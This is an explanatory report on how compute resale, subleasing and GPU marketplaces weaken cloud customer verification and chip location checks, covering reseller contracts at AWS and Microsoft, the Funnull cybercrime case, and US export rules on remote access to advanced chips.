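# Compute resale, subleasing and GPU marketplaces: what they do to cloud customer checks and to chip location checks

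## What do customer checks and chip location checks set out to prove?

Organisations that train or run large AI models often rent the hardware instead of buying it. They mainly rent specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit by the thousand in data centres and are used over the internet. Specialists call this computing power "compute", and a compute provider is a company that rents it out from chips it owns or operates. Customers may rent directly from a provider or go through an intermediary, which may be a reseller, a broker, an online marketplace, or a firm that has leased a cluster of chips and rents out part of it.

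Intermediaries complicate two kinds of check on who benefits from advanced chips. In customer verification, or "know your customer" (KYC), a provider checks who its customer is. Location attestation provides technical evidence of where a chip is. Both can serve export controls, but they establish different facts, so neither is a stronger version of the other.

### How renting works

In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the basic cloud service, the provider supplies servers, storage and networking remotely, and the customer runs its own software on them. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the business to the 2000s, when big internet platforms began to rent out spare server capacity. They write that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud held about two-thirds of a world market of roughly $180 billion in 2024.

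To rent chips, a customer opens an account and agrees to a contract, becoming the account holder. It orders a type and number of chips, gets remote access to them, loads its software and data, and starts work. The provider bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). When the contract ends, the provider rents the chips to the next customer. The chips stay in the same building throughout.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) reported that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips at the time usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that providers often built a cluster to suit one customer. Large orders need this arranging because thousands of chips in a large training run work on one calculation and constantly exchange intermediate results, so they need very fast connections to each other. Inference, which means running a finished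 model for its users, is easier to spread out because separate copies of the model can run in separate data centres.

The provider therefore learns much more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the customer is doing with it. Billing records show the chip type and the hours used, and the order shows how the chips are connected. Contracts usually keep the customer's code and data private, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see either. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the non-confidential information is still enough to work out how much computing a job has consumed and whether the job is large-scale training or inference, but knowing these two things does not tell the provider who the customer is.

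### Why governments want to know who is renting

Allison and Triolo identify three purposes behind US interest in cloud customers. The oldest is defence against hacking. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US and allied government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft cloud services.

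Export controls added another purpose. Rules issued in October 2022 and widened a year later stopped the chip designer Nvidia from selling its most advanced GPUs directly to Chinese companies, but did not clearly stop those companies from renting the same chips abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ranks of importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres went up there to supply computing power to China.

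Many lawmakers came to see such rental as a loophole, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 the government issued a rule against it. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

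The remaining purpose is to oversee the most powerful AI models, whoever trains them. Training such a model takes so much computing that few organisations can do it, and most of them rent at least part of what they need. A cloud provider's orders could therefore give a government early notice of who is trying to train one.

These purposes call for different information, so a check that serves one can be almost useless for another. A hacker may need only a few ordinary servers, so a check meant to catch hackers has to cover small accounts. An export-control official wants to know whether a company has a parent in China, even if its local subsidiary looks respectable. For oversight of large models, nationality matters less than how much computing power one developer has gathered in total and what it intends to train.

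### Who is the customer, who owns it, and what is the service for?

Customer verification comes from banking, where governments use it to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. In its fuller forms, it establishes who a customer is, who owns the customer, and what the customer wants the service for. Microsoft called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim (2023) then turned the idea into a detailed proposal for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The proposal became a starting point for later AI policy discussion of customer verification, though it has gaps that are also worth studying.

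To check a customer's identity, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors and tax number, and compare them with government registries. Egan and Heim expected little difficulty, because any company with a bank account has already provided most of this information.

The provider would also have to identify every beneficial owner, meaning a person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whether directly or through holding companies. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider would record each beneficial owner's full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identification number.

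The weakest part of the customer check is the high-level account the customer would give of what it wants the computing for. Egan and Heim conceded that a provider can hardly verify this account without looking at code and data it has promised not to look at, so they suggested using indirect signs. For example, if a customer says it will run a finished model and then orders a tightly connected cluster of the kind that training needs, the provider has grounds to ask again.

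The provider would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Some of the suggested warning signs, such as an unclear source of funds or an appearance on the Entity List (the US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions), come from documents. Others come from how the customer uses the service, such as internet addresses in a country of concern or large flows of data to and from such a country. These usage signs deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because they could point to whoever is connecting to the machines, who may not be the account holder.

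Egan and Heim wanted all this to apply only to very large users. They proposed to start at the amount of computing that had gone into GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, and expected that to catch a handful of projects. Two months later they endorsed the higher figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked), which was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one training run. A provider can estimate a customer's total from its own records:

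*operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved*

Heim and Egan worked through an example using Nvidia's H100, which peaks at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the number format they assumed. At 40 percent of that peak, 48,000 H100s would need about 60 days to reach the threshold. That is about 69 million chip-hours, or around $350 million at their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. They advised providers to set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and to cut off any customer that reached the threshold without having passed the check.

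An order of that size is hard to overlook, which is much of the reason Egan and Heim were optimistic about their proposal. They expected one group of customers far below the threshold and a very small group above it, whom the provider's sales staff would already know.

Egan and Heim expected evasion similar to "structuring" in banking. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller sums. An AI developer might likewise divide a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers look for single customers posing as many, and share information with each other. Because antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of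 their lists. To deal with shell companies, they relied on the ownership questions, a federal reporting requirement then due to begin in January 2024, and government spot checks.

Egan and Heim write far less about resale. Their list of information to collect includes investigating "sublessors" of the compute "where relevant", and they suggest in a footnote that investigators might search the dark web for undisclosed resale of substantial computing power. Their definition of a compute provider (any entity that provides access to computing power and infrastructure) is broad enough to include a reseller, but they do not specify what a reseller would have to ask its own customers or tell the company it buys from.

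The omission matters because resale gets around the safeguard the proposal relies on most. Splitting a training run over many small accounts has a technical drawback, since the chips lose their fast connections. A firm that leases a whole cluster and passes it on intact avoids this drawback. Its order also doesn't look odd to the sales staff, because a company that rents out clusters has an obvious reason to want many chips.

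Providers might also not try hard to check their customers, since a provider that earns money from every chip-hour is tempted, as banks were, not to ask too much. Egan and Heim recalled that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

### A claim about a chip

Location attestation is signed technical evidence of roughly where a chip is, produced using the chip itself. It does not show which person or company is using the chip.

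Heim and Egan make the case for wanting such evidence when they compare two ways to control access to AI computing. A government can regulate the sale and export of physical chips, or it can regulate renting access to them. The table gives their assessment as of December 2023.

| What the government wants to control | By regulating physical chips | By regulating rented access |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries obtain the technology | Yes at first export, with no direct control over later redistribution | Yes, if providers check end users well enough |
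| Who uses it | Limited to the first sale | Possible, through continuing customer verification |
| What they use it for | No control after the sale | Possible, because the volume of use indicates the scale of a project |
| Changing or ending access later | No means of doing so after export | High: the provider can restrict or shut off access at any time |

Heim and Egan concluded that rented access is the better point of control. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they feared it would send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own alternatives. Instead, they preferred to refuse very large amounts of computing to organisations on the Entity List. They also noted that the table's weak entries for physical chips might not be permanent, since researchers were studying mechanisms built into the chips that could restrict who uses them and how.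 Location attestation is more modest and would address the gap in the table's top row, where a government that approves an export to one country cannot tell whether the chips stayed there.

The favourable entries for rented access assume that the provider's customer is also the actual user, the person or company whose work runs on the chips. If the customer sublets, the provider's knowledge of who is using its chips stops at the first transaction, which is the same weakness Heim and Egan found in chip sales. Unlike a chip seller, the provider can still measure use and cut off access, but it may not know whose work it is measuring or when it should cut off access.

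Customer verification is meant to establish who has the account, and location attestation is meant to establish where the chip is. Neither check alone can establish whose work is running on the chip.

In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore leases 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre, passes a careful check of its registration and owners, and rents the whole cluster to a second company for three months. The provider's customer file is accurate, and location attestation, if the chips supported it, would correctly place all 2,000 in Malaysia. But the second company's name appears in neither record, and the provider will learn it only if the Singapore company passes it on or if how the chips are used reveals it.

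## How does an intermediary come between the verified account and the actual user?

The Singapore company in that example was the only intermediary between the provider and the user. Other arrangements involve several companies, and what the provider can find out depends on what each one does. Some intermediaries hold the account themselves, while others only introduce the customer to the provider.

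An authorised reseller sells a cloud company's services with that company's permission. A broker finds chips for a customer, usually for a commission. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It may lease a cluster from the cluster's owner and rent it out under its own name. A tenant may sublease chips that it leased for its own work but doesn't need. GPU marketplaces, some of which let individuals rent out their machines, can combine several of these roles.

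### What an authorised reseller passes on

Resale is easiest to follow at Amazon Web Services (AWS), because its documents set out who owns each account. Under AWS's *Distribution Seller Program Terms* (2021), AWS sells to an authorised distributor, the distributor sells to a reseller, and the reseller sells to the end customer, packaged with the reseller's own products or services. AWS may have changed these terms since, but its later guide for end customers describes the same basic structure.

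An end customer that buys through a reseller can have an AWS account in its own full legal name, opened with a company email address, and accept AWS's agreement directly. The reseller sets the price and sends the bill, but AWS has a contract with the company that uses the service.

Alternatively, the distributor opens the account and enters its own name as the company name. The end customer signs only with the reseller, which gives the customer a login. DeMuth and McCormick, in *AWS Control Tower Best Practices for AWS Solution Providers*, define an account's owner as whoever accepted AWS's customer agreement and owns the email address behind the "root" login, which can change almost anything in the account. By that definition, the distributor owns the account even if the end customer does all the work in it.

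AWS's 2021 terms require the distributor to send a monthly report listing each account with the end customer's company name, email domain, city, country and postcode, and the reseller's name. AWS learns more this way than a provider would from an ordinary sublease. But it gets the information second-hand, and the listed items don't include who owns the customer or what the customer wants the computing for, both of which Egan and Heim thought a provider should ask about.

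The reseller must also ensure that end customers do not sell, transfer or sublicense their logins for a distributor's account. AWS makes an exception for agents and subcontractors working on the customer's behalf. The exception is reasonable, since many companies hire outsiders to run their systems, but it lets an outside firm legitimately hold a login without being named in the monthly report.

Technical support through resellers also keeps AWS away from the user. AWS explains in a blog post that under "partner-led support" customers take technical questions to the reseller, which asks AWS if it cannot answer. Under the 2021 terms, AWS may withdraw this arrangement from resellers that fail to stop customers from contacting AWS directly. AWS presumably wants to avoid answering the same question twice, but its support staff then have little reason to talk to the people who use the machines.

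AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) describes two settings that determine how much the distributor can see. In the billing-only mode it sees the customer's usage and invoices, while in the fuller mode it controls what the customer's accounts can do and may gain access to the customer's content. An intermediary can therefore know more about the customer's work than AWS does. The guide also allows for a reseller that bought the service "directly or indirectly" from another company, so the chain may have more links than the three AWS names.

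Microsoft sells through a similar chain. According to its *Transition from Cloud Solution Provider direct-bill partner to indirect reseller*, the distributor creates the customer's "tenant" (the customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud) and places the customer's orders, while the reseller requests permission to administer the tenant. Microsoft blocks any new subscription order that lacks a valid reseller of record, according to *Indirect provider tasks in Partner Center*. A reseller that wants to buy from Microsoft without a distributor must meet the *Cloud Solution Provider authorization requirements*, which include a year's experience as a reseller, business vetting and at least $1 million in billed revenue. These checks give Microsoft more information about resellers than about their customers.

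### Brokers, leased clusters and subleases

In the simplest case, a broker collects offers from several providers, recommends one and earns a commission when the customer signs. The provider still contracts with the customer and can run its usual checks. But the broker can hide the customer from the provider if it signs in its own name and passes the chips on, which makes it a reseller even if it calls itself a broker.

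The owner of a leased cluster of chips may have no dealings with the users. It signs one lease with the neocloud, which finds customers, bills them and gives them logins. But the owner knows that the neocloud rents to others, so it can ask about customers before signing and write reporting duties into the lease.

A tenant may lease chips for its own research and pass the provider's check on that basis. If its plans change and it sublets half the cluster, the answers it gave were true when it signed but no longer describe who is using the chips. Unless the lease requires the tenant to report the change, the provider may have no reason to ask again.

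The technical form of the lease also affects what the provider can see. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that when one customer takes a whole server, the provider can keep a layer of its own management software on the machine or hand the machine over as "bare metal", leaving the customer responsible for all the software. An intermediary that takes bare metal can install its own system for creating accounts, and the provider would then have no list of the people who log in. The provider still controls the network and can measure things such as power consumption, but these measurements do not identify the user.

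The table compares these arrangements. The rows on authorised resellers follow AWS's documents. The other rows show each arrangement in its simplest form, because brokers' contracts and private leases vary from deal to deal.

| Arrangement | Who signs the contract? | Who takes the user's payment? | Who issues the logins? | Who can see the workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised reseller, user's own account | User with provider for the service; user with reseller for the price | Reseller or distributor | User holds the master login | Provider and distributor see usage; distributor may also see content if the user grants wider access |
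| Authorised reseller, distributor's account | Distributor with provider; user with reseller | Reseller | Reseller, or the distributor through it | Provider sees usage under the distributor's account; distributor controls the account |
| Broker that only makes introductions | User with provider; broker has a separate commission agreement | Provider | Provider | Provider sees usage; broker sees neither usage nor content |
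| Neocloud leasing another firm's cluster | Neocloud with chip owner; user with neocloud | Neocloud | Neocloud | Neocloud sees usage; chip owner may see little beyond power and network traffic |
| Tenant that subleases | Tenant with provider; user with tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Provider sees usage under the tenant's name; tenant sees more if it keeps administrative control |

Only two of these arrangements give the provider a contract with the actual user. In the others, the intermediary takes the user's money and issues the logins, so it is best placed to know who the user is, but it also has the most to lose by turning the user away.

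### Why companies rent through intermediaries

Most of these chains exist for ordinary business reasons, such as spare capacity. Suppose a company commits to renting 1,000 chips for a year at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. The commitment costs about $44 million. If the company needs only 60 percent of the chip-hours, it spends about $17.5 million on chip-hours it doesn't use. Subletting those at a loss, for $3 per chip-hour, would still recover about $10.5 million.

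Financing is another reason intermediaries exist. A company that borrows to build a cluster can reassure its lenders with a long lease from a large, creditworthy tenant. Many AI developers want chips for only a few weeks and could not sign such a lease. A neocloud can sign the long lease, rent to these developers for shorter periods, and keep the difference in price in return for the risk that machines sit idle.

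Ordinary cloud resale moves risk in a similar way. AWS's *Best Practices for Distributors in delegating and restricting access privileges* explains that when a reseller moves its accounts to a distributor, financial responsibility moves too. The distributor therefore needs full access to the "payer" account, which it uses to pay for all the others. The name on this account shows who carries the financial risk, so AWS has good commercial reasons to want the distributor's name there.

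A reseller can also bill customers in their own currency, deal with local taxes, speak their language and help them set up their systems. Governments buy through resellers too. In its access terms for US federal agencies, AWS (2020) gives the agency the right to use its services "solely as a sublicensee" of the reseller, and accepts no obligation of its own to provide them.

A provider therefore can't easily treat an intermediary as a warning sign, because it would have to suspect a large part of its legitimate business, including the US government. The same commercial reasons also discourage intermediaries from sharing what they know. DeMuth and McCormick advise resellers who don't want customers to see their margin to restrict those customers' access to AWS's cost-reporting tool. A neocloud has a similar motive to keep its customer list from the owner of its cluster, which might otherwise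 offer those customers a lower price directly.

### How a check can be accurate and still miss the user

The simplest failure is that the provider checks only its direct customer. This is not necessarily negligence. If a distributor opens an account and AWS verifies the distributor, AWS has correctly identified the other party to its contract. The monthly reports also name a party further down the chain, but they will not include an unauthorised subtenant.

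The provider may then rely on the intermediary to check the next customer, though the intermediary may have no duty to do so. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to address this. It would have required foreign resellers of US cloud services, as well as the providers, to identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024). Even an intermediary with such a duty may perform it badly. Allison and Triolo noted that it was unclear how cloud companies would verify some of the information the government wanted, and expected them to depend on customers' own accounts of matters such as safety testing. A small reseller has fewer staff to check customers than AWS and may be less willing to lose the sale.

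A user may also hide behind a company whose registered owners act on the user's behalf. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer or its beneficial owners. It also warns that customers can falsify much of the information providers usually collect, and that image generators may make documents easier to forge.

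These precautions help against false ownership, but they don't address resale. An ownership check traces shareholdings, but a sublease is a contract between companies that may have no owners in common. In the Singapore example, even the most thorough investigation of the tenant's shareholders would have found nothing wrong. The provider would have had to ask what the tenant was doing with the chips to find the second company.

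A user can also spread its demand over several sellers. Heim and Egan's example implied that 69 million H100 chip-hours would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a developer rents 80 million chip-hours, or 116 percent of that threshold, in equal shares through five resellers. Each reseller sells only 16 million, about 23 percent of the threshold and well below the level at which Heim and Egan wanted the first warning.

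*Governing Through the Cloud* describes the risk of developers splitting projects to stay under a computing threshold as probably manageable. Each new generation of leading models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer trying to stay under a threshold set just above current models would have to split its project among more than ten providers. Few companies could supply enough computing for even one share, and recruiting ten of them unnoticed would be difficult. The paper also says that a single provider could probably spot a project divided among its own data centres fairly easily, because it holds all the records.

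Intermediaries weaken both arguments. There may be few large data centres, but many companies can resell space in them, so a developer could find ten sellers without needing ten data centres. All five resellers in the example might rent from the same provider. That provider's billing records would include every chip-hour, but under five names, and an ordinary identity check would not prompt it to add them together.

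The five blocks of chips could do smaller jobs, but they would still lack the fast connections that one large training run needs. If they are in the same data centre, they have to be connected through the provider's network, and the provider should question a request to join the machines of five supposedly unrelated customers. Spreading demand is therefore a more serious problem for controls on who may use any advanced chips than for controls on the largest training runs.

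### Funnull and "infrastructure laundering"

There is a well-documented case from cybercrime of cloud accounts in other people's names. On 29 May 2025 the US government sanctioned Funnull Technology, a Philippines-based company, and Liu Lizhi, its Chinese administrator. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had described in January how Funnull served criminals who wanted to route their traffic through US cloud providers.

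According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment websites. In these "pig butchering" scams, the scammer befriends a victim online and persuades them to put money into a fake trading platform. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the virtual-currency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

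IP addresses at a reputable company are valuable to a scammer because they are hard to block. Security teams can block a host that serves mainly criminals, but blocking all of Amazon's addresses would cut off many legitimate businesses. *Infrastructure Laundering*, a report by the security research company Silent Push, coined its title phrase for the practice of renting addresses from mainstream hosts and connecting them to criminal clients' websites. The report counted more than 1,200 addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In December 2024, these two companies accounted for almost 40 percent of the addresses in Funnull's network.

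Amazon and Microsoft were closing the accounts. Most of the IP addresses lasted no more than a few weeks, and some only days, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones. Silent Push thinks the providers may never have seen Funnull as one large customer, because numerous "IP mules" set up or acquired accounts without disclosing whom they were acting for. This combines two of the failures described above, since a front concealed the user and its demand was spread over many accounts.

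Silent Push linked the rented addresses to Funnull without seeing any customer files. The domain name system allows one name to point to another, which points in turn to a server's address. Funnull's clients had hundreds of thousands of website names, but these led through a handful of names that Funnull controlled before reaching the rented addresses. Silent Push could list those addresses by looking up the few names Funnull controlled, regardless of who had opened the accounts. SecurityWeek quotes a similar finding by the FBI that, between October 2023 and April 2025, hundreds of domains using Funnull's infrastructure moved from one address to another on the same day or within the same period.

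Amazon disputed much of Silent Push's report. In a statement that Silent Push printed with the report, Amazon said it was already suspending the accounts when it received a draft, and that Funnull had acquired them by fraud and never paid for them. It denied profiting from the activity or ignoring it. It also objected to the word "laundering", which it took to imply that AWS made something illicit look legitimate. It said that abusive addresses in its cloud were no harder to detect or block than any others.

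How Funnull got the accounts matters more than the argument over the word. The Treasury describes bulk purchases from cloud companies around the world. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it received no money, though Funnull may have treated different providers differently. Silent Push saw signs of stolen or fraudulent accounts but acknowledged that it could see little of the process from outside. If criminals took over honest customers' accounts, a stricter identity check at sign-up would have found nothing wrong, and better login security would have helped more. If they used false names or paid people to open accounts, stricter checks might have stopped some of them. Gabrielle Hempel, an analyst at the security company Exabeam quoted in SecurityWeek, blames weak enforcement of customer checks in the cloud, which fits the second explanation better.

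The Funnull case is an imperfect guide to AI chips. A scam site can move to a new IP address cheaply and almost at once, but a company that loses a cluster of several thousand chips in the middle of a training run has to find another, probably by negotiating with a sales team. This gives the provider of a large cluster an advantage that Amazon lacked with Funnull. However, Silent Push could investigate Funnull from outside only because a scam website has to be open to its victims. A training run needs no public website, so independent researchers would have no comparable evidence to follow, and the provider and the intermediaries would hold almost all of it.

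### Does another layer make a check weaker or stronger?

Each extra company between the provider and the user can make the user harder to identify, but it could also carry out its own check, so a longer chain could in principle offer more chances to find out who the user is. The effect depends on whom each company has to check.

Suppose that a chip owner leases a cluster to company A, which rents it to B, which rents it to C, which serves the actual user. If each company checks only its own customer, the user's name must travel from C to B, from B to A, and from A to the owner. Say that each company passes on the true name 70 percent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the three results are independent, the probability that the owner learns the truth is

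*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34 percent*

Now suppose that A, B and C must each investigate the actual user for themselves, and that each again succeeds 70 percent of the time. All three fail with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is 0.027, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

*1 − 0.027 = 0.973, or about 97 percent*

The companies are equally competent in both cases, but a single failure breaks the chain in the first, while a single success is enough in the second.

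Both figures assume that one company's failure makes another's no more likely, which is doubtful. A, B and C may look at the same forged certificate or consult the same incomplete company register. C may prepare a customer file that A and B accept without doing their own checks. All three also have an interest in keeping the business.

Suppose instead that 20 percent of users have papers good enough to fool every company, and that each company identifies the remaining users 87.5 percent of the time. Each company's overall success rate is still 70 percent, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the chance that at least one company identifies the user falls from 97 to 80 percent, and no number of further checks of the same kind could raise it above 80. The chance that the user's name gets all the way up the chain rises from 34 to 54 percent, because the failures now tend to fall on the same users.

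The user may also choose its intermediaries. If 70 percent is the market average, some companies will do worse, and a user with something to hide has a reason to look for them. The table includes a case in which the user finds three companies that each succeed only half the time.

| Assumption | Each company checks its own customer and passes the name up: owner learns the truth | Each company checks the actual user: at least one finds the truth |
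|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, each 70% reliable | 34% | 97% |
| 20% of users fool everybody; each check still 70% reliable overall | 54% | 80% |
| All three always succeed or fail together | 70% | 70% |
| User picks three companies that are each 50% reliable, independently | 13% | 88% |

Independent checking does at least as well in every row, but A and B normally have no contract with the user and take no money from it. To investigate the user, they would have to know that it exists, and they would probably have to learn that from C, whose work they are supposed to be checking. If C conceals the user, A and B may carefully investigate the wrong company, in which case their two extra checks add nothing.

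When one company's check catches something, it also does little for the others unless that company reports what it found. If A and B have approved a customer and C has doubts, C has to report them to someone who can decide whether to stop the work. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest customers, about 14 percent will be flagged at least once. A provider that refused every flagged customer would lose a lot of legitimate business, but if it overruled most flags, it might overrule a correct one.

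## What does the law require of resellers, lessors and data centres?

A legal duty could give intermediaries a reason, which they otherwise lack, to investigate their customers and report what they find. US law matters most because US export controls still apply to advanced chips after they go abroad. The US government has tried two approaches. The first would have required cloud providers and their resellers to identify their customers. The second, now in force, requires companies that sell or hold advanced chips to find out who uses them, and to get a licence if too much of the computing power goes to companies from China or certain other countries.

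### From identifying customers to controlling chips

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement a January 2021 executive order on cloud abuse. The rule would have required every US provider of IaaS to run a written "customer identification program" for its foreign customers. Under section 7.303, the provider would also have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own programme, show that programme to the department on request, and close the account of any reseller that did not comply. This is a pass-down duty, meaning that an intermediary must verify its own customers and keep or report the result. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalising the rule.

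Even if the rule had been finalized, it would not have covered many intermediaries, because section 7.303 applied only to resellers of US cloud services. A Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out under its own name, for example, doesn't resell a US service.

Export controls can apply to that company through its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" if the entity or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. But the National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly say whether chips in Malaysia were "for" a Chinese company that rented them. BIS's general advice that computing capacity fell outside its regulations suggested that they were not.

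The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS then issued guidance on warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, in which it drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, among other things. BIS also warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for restricted-country companies to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that cannot look at its customers' work will struggle to know what a model is for, and so whether this licence requirement might apply.

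When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also caused confusion about the older controls. The rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement to another part of the regulations, so companies asked whether that requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS replied that it did. Meanwhile, BIS had begun to write customer checks into its conditions for individual sales. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China requires, among other conditions, that the recipient screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

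### A rule about chips that reaches rental

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the unusual authorship as a sign that government departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

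Its main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or "transfer (in-country)" advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. The data centre may be in any foreign country, including a friendly one.

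The rule formally controls the movement of hardware, but it also applies to rental because it treats a change of use as a movement. If a data centre imports its chips lawfully and later begins to supply restricted-country companies above the threshold, BIS considers this a transfer within the country, even though the chips do not move. The owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" must then get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to whoever has the equipment, including a company that played no part in importing it.

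The new rule partly supplies the control after the first sale that Heim and Egan found missing from chip regulation. A data centre's duty now lasts as long as it holds the chips, and it can't avoid this duty by buying servers assembled outside the United States. US export rules often ignore a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value comes from US parts, but the new rule withdraws this "de minimis" allowance when a company in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

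A company that needs a licence may still get one. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will consider each application on its merits, whereas it generally presumes that it will refuse licences for direct sales to companies from restricted countries. A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to rent chips that it could not buy.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

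A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

*1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

The threshold is 12 million and each H100 counts for 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s without passing it. The National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

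| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks of recent hardware are enough to reach the new threshold, which WilmerHale calls "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

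TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a company can use and not on how long it uses them. This makes it a very different test from the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Egan and Heim endorsed as the starting point for customer checks. On Heim and Egan's assumptions about the H100's speed, 758 of them running for 30 days would perform

*758 × 2.6 million seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations*

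That is less than 1 percent of 10<sup>26</sup>, yet it would require a licence. A restricted-country company that ran 757 H100s continuously for a year would perform about 12 times as many operations and stay below the threshold. The new rule would therefore cover many customers that a check designed for the largest training runs would miss, but a customer could still do a good deal of computing without triggering it by spreading the work over a longer period.

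### Which chips count together?

Customers could stay under a threshold on computing power by spreading their demand across sites, so the rule counts chips across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe these as facilities with physical or digital network connections that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also joins the three functions with "and", but Katten use "or". The difference could matter to an operator whose sites copy data to each other for backup but never share work.

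Suppose a Chinese group rents 700 H100s at each of three foreign data centres. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold. If the sites work as one pool, they are counted together, for a total of 2,100 chips and 33.2 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. If they have no connection, each site stays below the threshold and none needs a licence under section 744.24, even though the group rents the same number of chips.

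A group can't easily train one large model across unconnected sites, but it can use them for smaller jobs. So the linked-site test is better suited to stopping a large training run than to limiting the total computing power one group can rent.

It may also be hard to tell whether sites are linked. A customer could install its own software to divide work among three data centres owned by different companies. Each operator would see network traffic leaving its building but might not know where the other two sites were, or that they existed. Conversely, one operator can own several sites that don't count together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, which might lower the counted total.

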